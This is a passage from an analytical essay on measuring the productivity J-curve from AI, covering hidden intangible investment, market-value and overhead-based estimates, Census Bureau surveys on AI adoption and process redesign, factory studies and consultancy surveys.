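By the end of year five, official TFP is 2.5 percent below its true level. It catches up in year nine and then overshoots. Measured growth jumps from 0.9 to 2.0 percent in year six because hidden investment has stopped rising, even though firms are still spending as much as before. A forecaster might conclude from this jump that a transformation had just begun, when the economy had been improving at the same pace throughout.

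The two growth columns are almost identical at first. In year one, productivity data could not distinguish useful redesign from waste, and the gap in year two is smaller than ordinary noise in the statistics. By year five, the gap is nearly a percentage point. Census figures cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* suggest that part of an early dip may also be real disruption.

The dip can also last much longer than five years. With these rates of return and depreciation, measured growth stays too low for as long as hidden investment grows by more than 10 percent a year.

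### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

To use the formula on a real economy, someone has to put a number on N. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took theirs from the stock market. Investors who buy a company pay for all of its useful assets, including the ones that are missing from its accounts. In simplified form, the method estimates this equation across many companies:

market value = a + b₁ × ordinary assets + b₂ × computers + b₃ × research + error

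If a dollar of computers were worth only what it cost, b₂ would be 1. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson's *Intangible Assets* found it was about 12, so each dollar of computers came with roughly $11 of something else that investors valued. They interpreted the difference as training, new processes and organizational change.

The standard error of that estimate was about 4, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly $4 to $20. The coefficient also picks up anything that tends to accompany computers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same problem with research spending. A dollar of research stock was associated with $2.40 to $3.00 of market value, but this fell by about a quarter, to between $1.90 and $2.20, when they added a measure of overhead spending to the equation.

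Share prices cause a bigger problem. Suppose a company without debt has $10 billion of assets on its books and a market value of $25 billion, so that its hidden assets appear to be worth $15 billion. If its share price falls by 40 percent in a week, its market value drops to $15 billion and the estimate of its hidden assets to $5 billion. Two-thirds of its organizational capital would seem to have vanished, although its staff know as much as they did before. Applying the method to technology companies in March 2000 and again in October 2002 would have given a similar result.

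Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the research coefficient separately for each year from 1962 to 2017 and found that it varied a great deal with general stock-market valuations. Even in calm markets, the method can't separate the value of assets a firm built from the cost of installing equipment quickly, since rivals would have to pay for both to catch up. A company may also be worth more than its assets because it has few competitors, which has nothing to do with how it organizes work.

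### What the 15.9 percent estimate rests on

In 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 15.9 percent gap between corrected and official US TFP at the end of 2017. Most of the gap built up from the 1990s onward, so spread over 25 years it averages about 0.6 percentage points a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no company data on software and hardware to estimate the coefficient themselves, so in their 2018 draft they rounded the earlier figure of about $12 down to $10 of market value for each dollar of software or hardware. With this multiplier, correcting for software alone raised estimated TFP at the start of 2017 by 18.2 percent, and correcting for hardware raised it by 4.4 percent. The draft's combined estimate for the end of 2017, which also covered research, was 22 percent. The published figure is lower, which gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on choices of data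 and method.

The estimate depends most on the multiplier. If software investment is 2 percent of output and the multiplier is 10, hidden investment is 9 × 2 percent, or 18 percent of output. Economists who add up firms' spending on all intangibles, counted and uncounted, get only 10 to 15 percent. The correction is proportional to the multiplier minus one, so a multiplier of 5 would cut the software correction from 18.2 percent of output to about 8 percent. The true gap in 2017 could well have been half the published estimate.

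*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise for listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020. It estimates the multipliers for software and organizational capital instead of assuming them. The table shows how much official figures understated annual TFP growth, in percentage points.

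| Asset | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Research | At most 0.4 | Smaller, and none in Britain |
| Software | Up to 1.4 | Mostly below 0.4 in Britain and Germany, flat in France and Japan |
| Organizational capital | Understated for most of the period | Up to 0.8 in Britain, small elsewhere |
| All combined | Up to 1.6, in 2019 | Much smaller |

Bounfour and colleagues conclude that firms in continental Europe and Japan have been reluctant to pay for large organizational changes, and that the productivity gap with the United States is wider than it looks. That is plausible, but American share prices rose strongly in the same years, and a method based on market value would count high prices as hidden assets. The result for France is also puzzling, because its recorded investment in intangibles was about the same share of output as America's (16 percent against 16.3), yet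 it appears to have had very little hidden investment.

Some coefficients were below 1, which would mean that a dollar of research or software was worth less than a dollar to investors and that hidden investment was negative. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as statistical anomalies and replaced them with estimates for all five countries combined. They reached the same conclusions when they instead assumed zero hidden investment in those cases. The flat result for software in France and Japan comes partly from such coefficients, so it is weak evidence that firms there spent little on redesign.

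The American figure peaked in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so investors at the time were mostly valuing something other than generative AI. A forecaster using this measure would have had a strong signal for over a decade without being able to tell which technology it reflected.

### Overhead spending and staff time

Company accounts are a less volatile source. Most firms report selling, general and administrative costs, which cover sales staff, head office, advertising and other overhead. Following a convention in the finance literature, researchers treat 30 percent of these costs as investment in organizational capital, then add up each year's investment and subtract depreciation.

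If a firm spends $1 billion a year on overhead, the convention counts $300 million of it as organizational investment. If the assets depreciate by 40 percent a year, as Bounfour and colleagues assume for their version, the stock settles at $300 million ÷ 0.4, or $750 million. At 20 percent it settles at $1.5 billion. Nobody has observed either rate directly, and the 30 percent share is the same whether a firm reorganized last year or hasn't changed since 1995.

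The method is especially poorly suited to AI. A firm that redesigns its back office around AI and needs half as many administrators will report lower overhead, so its organizational capital would appear to shrink just after the firm had invested in it.

Researchers can also estimate this investment from the pay of the people who do the work. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel counted a fifth of managers' pay as investment in organizational structure. Statisticians already value the software that firms write for themselves in a similar way, from the cost of the programmers. If the insurer has 30 people working on its claims process at $120,000 each, and they spend half their time on changes that will last, it is investing $1.8 million a year. The head count is easy to check, but the share of time is a guess, and using one fifth instead of half lowers the estimate to $0.72 million.

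In 2020, Prasanna Tambe and co-authors used employment data to measure firms' digital capital. Bounfour and colleagues report that the study found a positive relationship between digital capital and productivity growth. Job adverts can provide a similar measure within days, but they only show whom a firm would like to hire. They miss retrained staff and outside consultants, who did much of the work in the software projects of the 1990s. Employers also list fashionable skills in adverts for jobs that hardly need them.

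| Method | What it measures | Delay | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | What investors will pay beyond recorded assets | Short for prices, up to a year for accounts | Bubbles and weak competition look like hidden assets |
| Overhead spending | A fixed share of administrative costs | Months | Savings from redesign look like falling investment |
| Staff time | Pay of people who build systems and processes | Days for adverts, often a year or more for occupation surveys | The share of time spent on lasting changes is a guess |

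Of the three, staff time is probably the best for forecasting. Its errors are large but fairly constant, so the trend can be informative even if the level is wrong, and it is the only one that can show what kind of work people are doing. Market value is mainly useful for checking whether investors think the work has created any value.

### What is different about AI

Firms used to buy software licences, which statisticians record as investment, but they mostly rent AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes two main ways in which AI companies sell their models. Customers can connect their own software to a model and pay by the amount of text processed, or they can pay a monthly or yearly subscription for a finished product. For a business, both are running costs, like the consultants' fee.

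Paying for AI by subscription makes its users' investment look smaller than it would if they bought licences. Bounfour and colleagues tried to correct for this by treating 3 percent of overhead as software investment in all five countries, with depreciation of 33 percent a year. The 3 percent is the share of overhead that went to information and communication costs in a Japanese government survey. The correction is rough, since American firms may spend very differently. It is also debatable in principle, because a firm that cancels its subscription has no model left. The firm does keep what it built around the model, such as its instructions, tests and approval rules, but the fee doesn't measure that. Two insurers could pay the same fee even if one has rebuilt its claims department and the other uses the model to tidy up emails.

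Brookings, an American think tank, points out in *Counting AI* that people use free AI tools and that software companies add AI features to existing products without raising the price. The time that users save doesn't appear directly as output or investment.

Imported hardware causes a different error. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualized rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of this equipment was imported. If a company spends $100 billion on servers and imports $70 billion of them, investment rises by $100 billion, but GDP rises by only $30 billion because statisticians subtract imports.

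This is why estimates of AI's contribution to growth differ so much. Jason Furman of Harvard, cited in The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, attributed roughly 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related capital. Carpinelli and colleagues find a smaller contribution once they subtract imports. Productivity calculations, however, add the whole $100 billion to the capital stock, whether or not the servers were imported. If the servers take a year to earn much, measured inputs rise before output does and measured TFP falls short. The shortfall resembles the first half of a J-curve, even though official statistics count the investment.

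The price of a given amount of AI computing also falls very fast, and statisticians struggle to measure the decline accurately. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on servers this year and again next year, while the price of the same computing power halves. The firm buys twice as much computing power in the second year, but if the official price index records a fall of only 20 percent, the statistics show a rise of 25 percent. They then understate capital growth and overstate TFP growth. This error could partly cancel the shortfall in measured TFP growth in the early years of a J-curve.

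A price error in AI services that one domestic firm sells to another doesn't affect total GDP, but it shifts measured productivity between industries. If statisticians miss part of a price fall, they underestimate the AI company's output and, by the same amount, the AI services its customers used. The customers then look more productive than they are. Forecasters who compare industries to see which have redesigned their work could mistake the unmeasured price fall for redesign.

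Recent estimates leave the amount of unmeasured AI investment uncertain. Bontadini and colleagues studied software that statisticians already count, together with the research behind it. They estimate that making and using it contributed half of the 2 percent annual growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the 1.2 percentage point rise in the growth rate compared with 2012 to 2017. They regard this as an early effect of AI, but the figures cover all software, including the cloud services and remote-work tools that firms bought during the pandemic, so AI's share could be much smaller.

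They also point out that AI has started from a larger base than earlier technologies. Steam engine production reached 4 percent of British GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared, while software has already reached that share. Since hidden investment matters in proportion to its share of output, measurement errors from AI could become significant sooner than they did for steam. Their central projection is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. This projection is calculated from past trends in software and other intangibles, and does not measure what firms are now spending on redesign.

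### Could any productivity figure refute the J-curve?

Critics can object that the J-curve can explain any productivity trend, since weak growth can be attributed to current investment and strong growth to the returns on earlier investment. Bounfour and colleagues, for example, interpret the weak American productivity growth of the 2010s as partly a result of unmeasured investment, and also find the later rebound consistent with their results.

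The 2025 figures prompted the same argument. According to SmarterX, an AI training company, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by 2.7 percent that year and that the long-awaited surge had arrived. The Economist, working from GDP and hours before the official figures came out, estimated 1.9 percent, slightly below the long-run average. The 0.8-point gap between the two estimates is about as large as the effect people were looking for. Ma (2026) described in Fortune how the J-curve had entered the debate, with some observers unconvinced that the change had begun.

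This criticism is fair to the J-curve as a story, but the formula allows hidden investment to explain weak growth only while that investment is rising quickly. In an economy of about $30 trillion, such as the United States, hidden investment must rise by at least $150 billion in a year to hide half a percentage point of growth. To hide that much every year for five years, annual hidden investment must end up $750 billion higher, or 2.5 percent of GDP, and higher still after allowing for the assets already built. Firms can't spend that much on reorganization without hiring people and paying consultants. If hiring and consulting revenue are flat while productivity disappoints, the J-curve doesn't explain the weak productivity.

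Hidden investment also can't explain weak measured productivity growth indefinitely. If it started at 5 percent of output and grew 10 percent a year faster than output, it would reach about a third of output after twenty years, which is implausibly large.

In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2018 draft, using the formula to correct for hidden investment made the productivity slowdown larger, even though hidden investment had looked like a natural explanation for it. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, while corrected growth fell from 2.53 to 0.85 percent. The correction raised growth more in the earlier period because hidden investment had also been growing quickly in the late 1990s.

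They assumed, however, that the amount of hidden investment per dollar of software or hardware stayed constant. They acknowledge that if this multiplier had risen in recent years, the official figures would have missed more of the recent growth. A forecaster could therefore make the data fit the J-curve by raising the multiplier. To prevent this, forecasters have to choose the measure of hidden investment and the multiplier before seeing the productivity data.

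The draft also proposes a test of whether a technology is general-purpose. A technology fails at a given time if firms' investment in it doesn't come with economically significant intangibles. AI could fail if investors valued a dollar of AI equipment at about a dollar, though a bubble could raise that valuation enough for AI to pass.

The most convincing refutation would come from comparing industries. In the ten-year example, measured growth overshoots as soon as hidden investment levels off, but it would not if the spending were wasted. Suppose the industries that had spent the most on AI have kept their spending on redesign, training and data work flat for three years, and their TFP has still not grown faster than TFP in industries that spent little. Then the spending probably built nothing of lasting value, and forecasters should stop counting it as evidence that transformative deployment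 is on the way.

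## Tracking process redesign

The US Census Bureau has twice asked firms directly whether they have redesigned their work. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses and produces new figures every two weeks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added a supplement with questions about what firms used AI for and what they had changed in order to use it.

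The second question matters more, because an assessor at the insurance company could spend years using AI to summarize claim files without any change to the surrounding steps, hand-offs or checks.

### What firms told the Census Bureau

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. The weighted rate is higher because large firms adopt more. If nine firms had 10 employees each, one had 910, and only the large firm used AI, the adoption rate would be 10 percent of firms but 91 percent weighted by employment.

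In April, the Federal Reserve (2026) compared the 18 percent with the 78 percent from the Atlanta Fed's business survey, which weights by employment. The higher figure is closer to AI's reach across the economy, but it counts all of a firm's employees even if only the marketing department uses AI.

Fifty-seven percent of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common, although production was where factories gained most from electricity.

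The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that, nationally, about 10 percent of AI-using firms had replaced an employee's task with AI, and 16 percent had replaced existing software or equipment. Just over half selected none of the listed effects, which also included supplementing employees' work.

The closest thing to an official measure of process redesign is the Bureau's question about what operational changes a firm had made in the last six months to use AI. The Bureau had asked the same thing in an earlier supplement in the winter of 2023–24. Firms could pick more than one kind of change, and the shares from that round show which kinds they reported.

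| Change made in order to use AI | AI-using firms, past six months | Firms expecting to use AI, next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Trained current staff | 20.8% | 41.9% |
| Developed new workflows | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| Bought cloud services or storage | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Changed how they collect or manage data | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Used vendors or consultants to install AI | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| Bought computing power or special equipment | 5.9% | 12.2% |
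| Hired staff trained in AI | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| None | 50.5% | 26.7% |

Only 5 to 9 percent of firms used AI at the time, depending on the question, so between 1 and 2 percent of all American firms had developed new workflows for it.

The NC Department of Commerce reports that two years later, most AI-using firms in the state still had not made any operational changes. Among those that had, new workflows and staff training were again the most common. North Carolina's figures were close to the national ones on every measure the department compared. If the same is true here, fewer than 9 percent of American firms had changed how they operate in order to use AI.

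Task replacement points the same way. In 2023–24, 26.6 percent of AI-using firms had AI doing tasks that employees used to do, or between 1.3 and 2.3 percent of all firms. In 2025–26, 10.1 percent of AI-using firms did, or about 1.8 percent of all firms. Reported AI use at least doubled between the two periods, while the share of all firms reporting replacement hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the later question listed replacement as one item among several, and people tend to tick fewer items in a list than they would say yes to if asked about each separately. But the pattern is what a forecaster would expect if most new users were only adding a tool.

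Bonney and colleagues also found that firms reported better commercial performance if they used AI in more functions, used it for more tasks or made more operational investments (training, new workflows and technology purchases). Firms that used AI in more functions and made more operational investments were also more likely to have cut jobs because of AI. Use by individual workers was not significantly linked to job cuts once the researchers controlled for the other two factors.

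That split is encouraging for the indicator. If "new workflows" meant only tips for using a chatbot, it probably wouldn't correlate with job cuts when ordinary use does not. Still, only 2 percent of AI-using firms reported cutting jobs, which is roughly 420 firms if 18 percent of the survey's 117,000 respondents used AI. The performance result also comes from a single point in time, and firms that were already doing well may have had more money to train people.

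### How far to trust the survey

About 10 percent of the businesses in the sample answered during the supplement, according to Bonney and colleagues. With 117,000 responses, sampling error is tiny, but the firms that answered may differ from those that didn't. The Bureau can adjust for things it knows about every firm, such as size and industry, but not for interest in AI.

If AI-using firms were twice as likely to respond as other firms, a measured AI-use rate of 18 percent would mean a true rate of about 10 percent. If they were half as likely to respond, perhaps because they were busier, the true rate would be about 31 percent. The actual difference in response rates is probably smaller, but the true rate is still less certain than the published error bars suggest.

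The trend is safer, since a constant bias mostly cancels out when a forecaster compares periods. But the Bureau broke the trend in November 2025, when it stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in any business function. A firm that used AI only to draft job adverts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the new wording because a large share of American work happens in the back office, where AI may raise productivity first. It also quotes a Census economist's objection that the Bureau could no longer track adoption from 2023 onwards. Both points are right. The new wording is probably better for process redesign, because the insurer's claims process could easily have fallen outside a question about production, but it makes the two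 supplements hard to compare. Poleg's *Firms using AI* sensibly draws the change as a visible break in the chart.

Since the break, the biweekly figures have risen slowly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports an AI use rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, ending at 19.8 percent. The rate was 37 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14 percent in retail. AI use rose among firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones.

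The Bureau also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months, and their answers have become fairly good forecasts. A July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, compares these expectations with later results. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, a little over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

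One accurate forecast is limited evidence, and a forecast of no change would have missed by only about three points. The expectations also concern adoption rather than workflow redesign. In the 2023–24 supplement, 38 percent of firms that expected to use AI also expected to develop new workflows, nearly twice the share of existing users who had done so in the previous six months. Nobody has published a check on whether they followed through. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries. Firms seem to predict their use of AI better than its effects on them.

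### Early losses in American factories

Surveys can show that firms say they are changing, but researchers need production records to measure how the change affects output. The best such records for AI come from factories. McElheran and co-authors ran surveys with the Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021 and linked them to performance data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. The AI they studied is older than today's models. A typical use is a camera system that learns to spot defects in finished parts.

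McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, first compared factories that used more AI with factories that used less, controlling for size, management, other digital technology and many other factors. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use, a typical difference between two factories, was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP).

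That comparison may make AI's effect look better than it is, because well-run factories are more likely to try AI. So the researchers also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a factory's productivity only by affecting whether it uses AI. Theirs was based on whether a lack of AI skills had held the factory back. Suppose, for illustration, that factories without this obstacle are 10 percentage points more likely to use AI and are 4 percent less productive on average. If AI use is the only reason for the difference, the extra 10 percent of factories that adopted it must account for the whole loss, so their own average loss is 4% ÷ 0.10, or 40 percent.

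The actual estimate was a loss of about 44 percent. It applies only to factories whose decision to adopt AI depended on the obstacle, not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted it anyway, and McElheran and colleagues warn against reading it as typical. It also depends on the assumption that a factory's AI skills affect productivity only through AI, which is hard to verify. For manufacturing as a whole, I would put more weight on the 1.33 percent figure, though the true average loss could be several times larger.

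McElheran and colleagues could also see part of how the losses happened, and some of the signs would have been visible from outside. Factories that took up AI held more work in progress, the half-finished goods waiting between one step and the next. This is unusual in an industry that has spent decades trying to keep such stocks low. The stock depends on how long each item spends in the factory:

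work in progress = items finished per day × days each item spends in the factory

A plant that finishes 1,000 items a day and takes five days to make each one has 5,000 unfinished items at any time. If a new inspection system makes the old hand-offs clumsy and each item takes six days, that number rises to 6,000 with no change in output. The plants also bought more industrial robots, which suggests they were changing the physical process as well as the software. They shed workers in the short term.

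An outsider can follow these signs using published data. The Census Bureau reports manufacturers' stocks of work in progress every month, many listed companies include them in their accounts, and robot sales figures are published yearly. None of these figures is specific to AI. Stocks of work in progress also rise when a missing part holds up a production line, as happened to many manufacturers in 2021. The useful signal would be stocks rising faster in industries that use a lot of AI than in similar industries that don't.

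The losses did not last for most adopters. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years, while employment in the sector fell by 1.5 percent. Older plants suffered most of the early losses, and about half of their TFP loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked before.

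These gains cover only the businesses that survived. The researchers don't know the year in which each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't tell when losses turned into gains. A forecaster can conclude that the dip is partly real disruption, not just measurement error, and that some plants recovered within about four years.

### Where AI paid off at 58 companies

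Offices have no stock of half-finished goods to measure, so the evidence of process redesign there comes mostly from interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI.

AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) draws on interviews covering nearly 300 uses of AI. The high-value uses tended to come with new roles, different approval routes, or a department that the company had shrunk or rebuilt. The low-value ones were mostly tasks such as help with presentations and quick data queries, which fitted into the existing working day. A hotel operations director explained why such tools stay small: "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work."

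About 55 percent of the uses raised output or quality, and about 19 percent produced no business value. In roughly a quarter of those failures, checking the AI's work took up the time it saved. Too much AI output to review was also the most common obstacle, with 49 mentions, compared with 43 for employee resistance, 42 for the need for expert review and testing, and four for regulation.

The review queue is the office equivalent of a factory's work in progress. Suppose a team used to write and check 20 reports a day. With AI it drafts 40, but the reviewers can check only 25. Drafting doubles but finished output rises by only 25 percent, and the queue grows by 15 reports a day, reaching 300 after 20 working days. To gain more, the company has to change how it reviews reports, for instance by deciding which need a full review and which can be checked by sampling.

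Some companies built tools without redesigning any processes. One law firm's central team built automations that hardly anyone used. At another company, employees built their own replacement for a product that cost $10,000 a year, which someone then had to maintain. Both would count as adoption in a survey, and the second might also count as a new workflow.

The sample is the main weakness. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers picked companies for range, from start-ups to century-old firms, and did not try to make them representative. All were paying customers of the company that interviewed them, so firms that had tried Claude and given up were missing, which would inflate the 55 percent. It is less obvious that this would create the link between value and reorganization, but other things could. Companies put their effort into the uses they expect to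 be valuable, and a manager who has just rebuilt a department has good reason to describe the result as worthwhile.

### What the consultancies' surveys are worth

McKinsey runs one of the few surveys that ask about workflow redesign every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 1,719 people surveyed in May and June. It classifies an organization as a "high performer" if the respondent credits AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit and describes AI's value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Only a quarter of the other organizations had done so. The link between redesign and success deserves some suspicion because McKinsey sells advice on reorganizing companies around AI.

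Dividing one share by the other gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. The counts below take the shares as 74 percent of the survey's 92 high performers and 25 percent of the 1,429 others.

| | High performers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned workflows | 68 | 357 | 425 |
| Did not | 24 | 1,072 | 1,096 |
| Total | 92 | 1,429 | 1,521 |

Of the organizations that had redesigned their workflows, 16 percent were high performers, compared with 2 percent of those that had not. So redesign looks close to necessary for large gains, but it was far from sufficient. Some of the organizations that redesigned their workflows and had not yet seen such gains may have started recently.

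The ratio is probably too high. The same person reported both the redesign and the profit, and people who believe in a project tend to overstate both. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organization regularly used AI, compared with fewer than one in five firms in the Census survey, so the sample leans heavily towards large companies that are enthusiastic about AI.

Tinkoff and colleagues also report results that have no marketing value. The share of respondents who credited AI with any operating profit was 37 percent, about the same as the year before, and the share of high performers stayed at 6 percent, but 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. This is the pattern to expect when people have the tool but the work around them hasn't changed. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports even weaker results, with 89 percent of executives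 in four countries seeing no effect on labour productivity over the past three years.

Survey estimates of process redesign depend mostly on who answers and how the question is worded. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) has the highest figure.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, 2023–24 | The firm developed new workflows to use AI in the past six months | 20% of AI-using firms |
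| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | The organization fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI | About 28% of AI-using organizations |
| BCG, 2026 | The organization is redesigning end-to-end workflows | 57%, up from 50% in 2025 |

The bottom row describes the most ambitious change but gets the most agreement. Read literally, the table would mean that more organizations are rebuilding whole processes than have developed a new workflow. Employees of large companies that are running an AI programme probably say yes to BCG's question because they have heard about the programme. The 57 percent figure isn't informative, but the 7-point rise may be if the sample was similar in both years.

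### Process redesign against the five tests

Process redesign's main strength as an indicator is its specificity to AI. The Census Bureau asks what a firm changed *in order to use AI*, so a firm that bought cloud storage for remote workers should leave that purchase out. No measure from electrification or computing was as direct. To keep growth in adoption from obscuring the trend in redesign, a forecaster should track the share of all firms that have redesigned their processes. If adoption rose from 18 to 30 percent of firms while the share of adopters with new workflows fell from 20 to 12 percent, the share of all firms with new workflows would stay at 3.6 percent.

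The survey measure is weaker on cost. Real redesign is expensive, but a firm can tick a box without spending anything, and "developed new workflows" could describe a rebuilt claims department or a new way of drafting emails. The Census Bureau keeps individual answers confidential, so its respondents have little reason to exaggerate, which is an advantage over company announcements and probably over consultancies' surveys. Spending would be a better measure, but the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that the cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems can't be observed directly and is hard to quantify.

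It is uncertain whether redesign starts early enough to give useful warning. In factories, disruption preceded growth by up to four years. Company-wide software projects in the 1990s took 31 months to show their first benefits. If AI redesign takes as long, the warning time depends heavily on how soon the survey data appear. The Census Bureau released its results only about three months after it finished collecting them, but the supplements were two years apart, and it planned the latest one for a single cycle (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey*, 2025). A firm that started redesigning just after one supplement would not appear in the data until the next, so in the worst case the warning shrinks to 31 − 24 − 3, or 4 months. Asking the question about operational changes every quarter would leave about two years of warning.

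No one has a record of how often process redesign gives a false alarm across the whole economy. The closest evidence is the McKinsey survey, in which most organizations that redesigned their work reported little profit from it. With robots, heavy redesign in a few industries left the national figures almost unchanged. A forecaster who therefore discounts McKinsey's likelihood ratio from 3 to 2, halfway to the uninformative value of 1, would raise a 10 percent probability of transformative deployment to about 18 percent after seeing a signal. The Census figures don't yet show one, since fewer than one firm in ten reports any operational change.

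## Tracking organizational restructuring

An insurer can redesign every step of its claims process without changing its staff or their supervisors. Few firms can have restructured their organizations around AI, since probably fewer than one in ten American firms has changed its operations to use it. Some economists have therefore studied what firms had built before they started using AI.

### Capacity built up before AI

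If AI needs organizational capital, firms that already have plenty of it should adopt first, and a forecaster could spot them in old company accounts. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, tested this on American listed companies. They used OpenAI's records to see which companies first bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organizations, in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. They then estimated:

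chance of adopting in a given year = b × log(1 + stock per employee) + effects of size, revenue, assets and industry

Each stock is what a company had accumulated by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, from its spending on overhead, research or software. The table gives b for each stock, with the standard error in brackets.

| Stock in 2021 | All companies | Without technology and research-heavy sectors |
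|---|---|---|
| Overhead | 0.020 (0.005) | 0.010 (0.007) |
| Research | 0.004 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Software | 0.008 (0.003) | 0.006 (0.006) |

Doubling overhead per employee is associated with a rise of about 1.4 percentage points in the chance of adopting that year (0.020 × ln 2, because the stock is in logarithms). This is sizeable, since only about 3 percent of the companies in the data were adopters.

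Outside the technology and research-heavy sectors, only the research result is still statistically significant. The overhead estimate halves, and its margin of error includes both zero and the original 0.020. The software estimate uses just 477 observations. The research result probably remains significant because the comparison is largely between companies that do some research and companies that do none.

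All five researchers work for OpenAI, as staff or contractors. They could see only OpenAI's customers, so a company that had bought a rival's AI system counted as a non-adopter.

*More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the 2020 management scores of 1,292 British firms predicted which ones used AI in 2023, leaving out firms that considered AI irrelevant to their business. The scores come from an official survey and rate firms from 0 to 1 on how they set targets, track performance, solve problems and promote staff.

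Management scores predicted AI adoption, though not strongly. *More than Just Plug & Play*, a September presentation by Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), reports coefficients of 0.25 to 0.28. A typical gap between two firms' scores is 0.16, so the better-managed firm was 4 or 5 percentage points more likely to use AI, in a sample where about a third of firms did. The average score was 0.610 among adopters and 0.586 among other firms. A randomly chosen adopter would have had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-adopter only about 54 percent of the time.

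The same scores did not predict the use of robots, specialized equipment or specialized software, after controls for size, industry and productivity. This suggests that well-run firms were not simply buying more of everything. The practices that mattered most for AI were tracking performance and setting targets. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were also more likely to use AI, much as decentralized firms invested more in computers in the 1990s.

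Management scores may also help a forecaster judge which firms will carry out their stated plans. The UK's Office for National Statistics (2025) found that among firms planning in 2023 to adopt AI, those with higher scores were more likely to have adopted it in 2024.

These stocks only weakly predict who will adopt AI, and nobody has shown that they predict who will gain from it. Chatterji and colleagues did not measure productivity. Coyle and colleagues report that adopters later had faster productivity and employment growth, but not whether the better-managed adopters gained more. Existing practices can also put a firm at a disadvantage during the change. The older American factories that McElheran and co-authors studied lost productivity partly because they abandoned practices that had worked.

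Stocks of overhead capital also can't show when adoption will happen, because they change slowly. If overhead capital depreciates by 20 percent a year, as Chatterji and colleagues assume, a company that raises its overhead spending by 10 percent increases the stock by only 2 percent in the first year. Forecasters can use old stock data to choose which firms to watch, but they need a measure that responds faster to see whether those firms are changing.

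### What changed inside Anthropic

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of a company restructuring around AI. They studied their own employer, an AI developer, and suggested that it could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy.

By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the Anthropic employees directing them. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the researchers added up the time agents ran, left out any wait of more than 30 minutes, and compared the total with a 40-hour week for each employee. Someone who kept six agents running for all 40 hours would match the average. The ratio measures how much work people delegate, and agents could log many hours while producing little of value.

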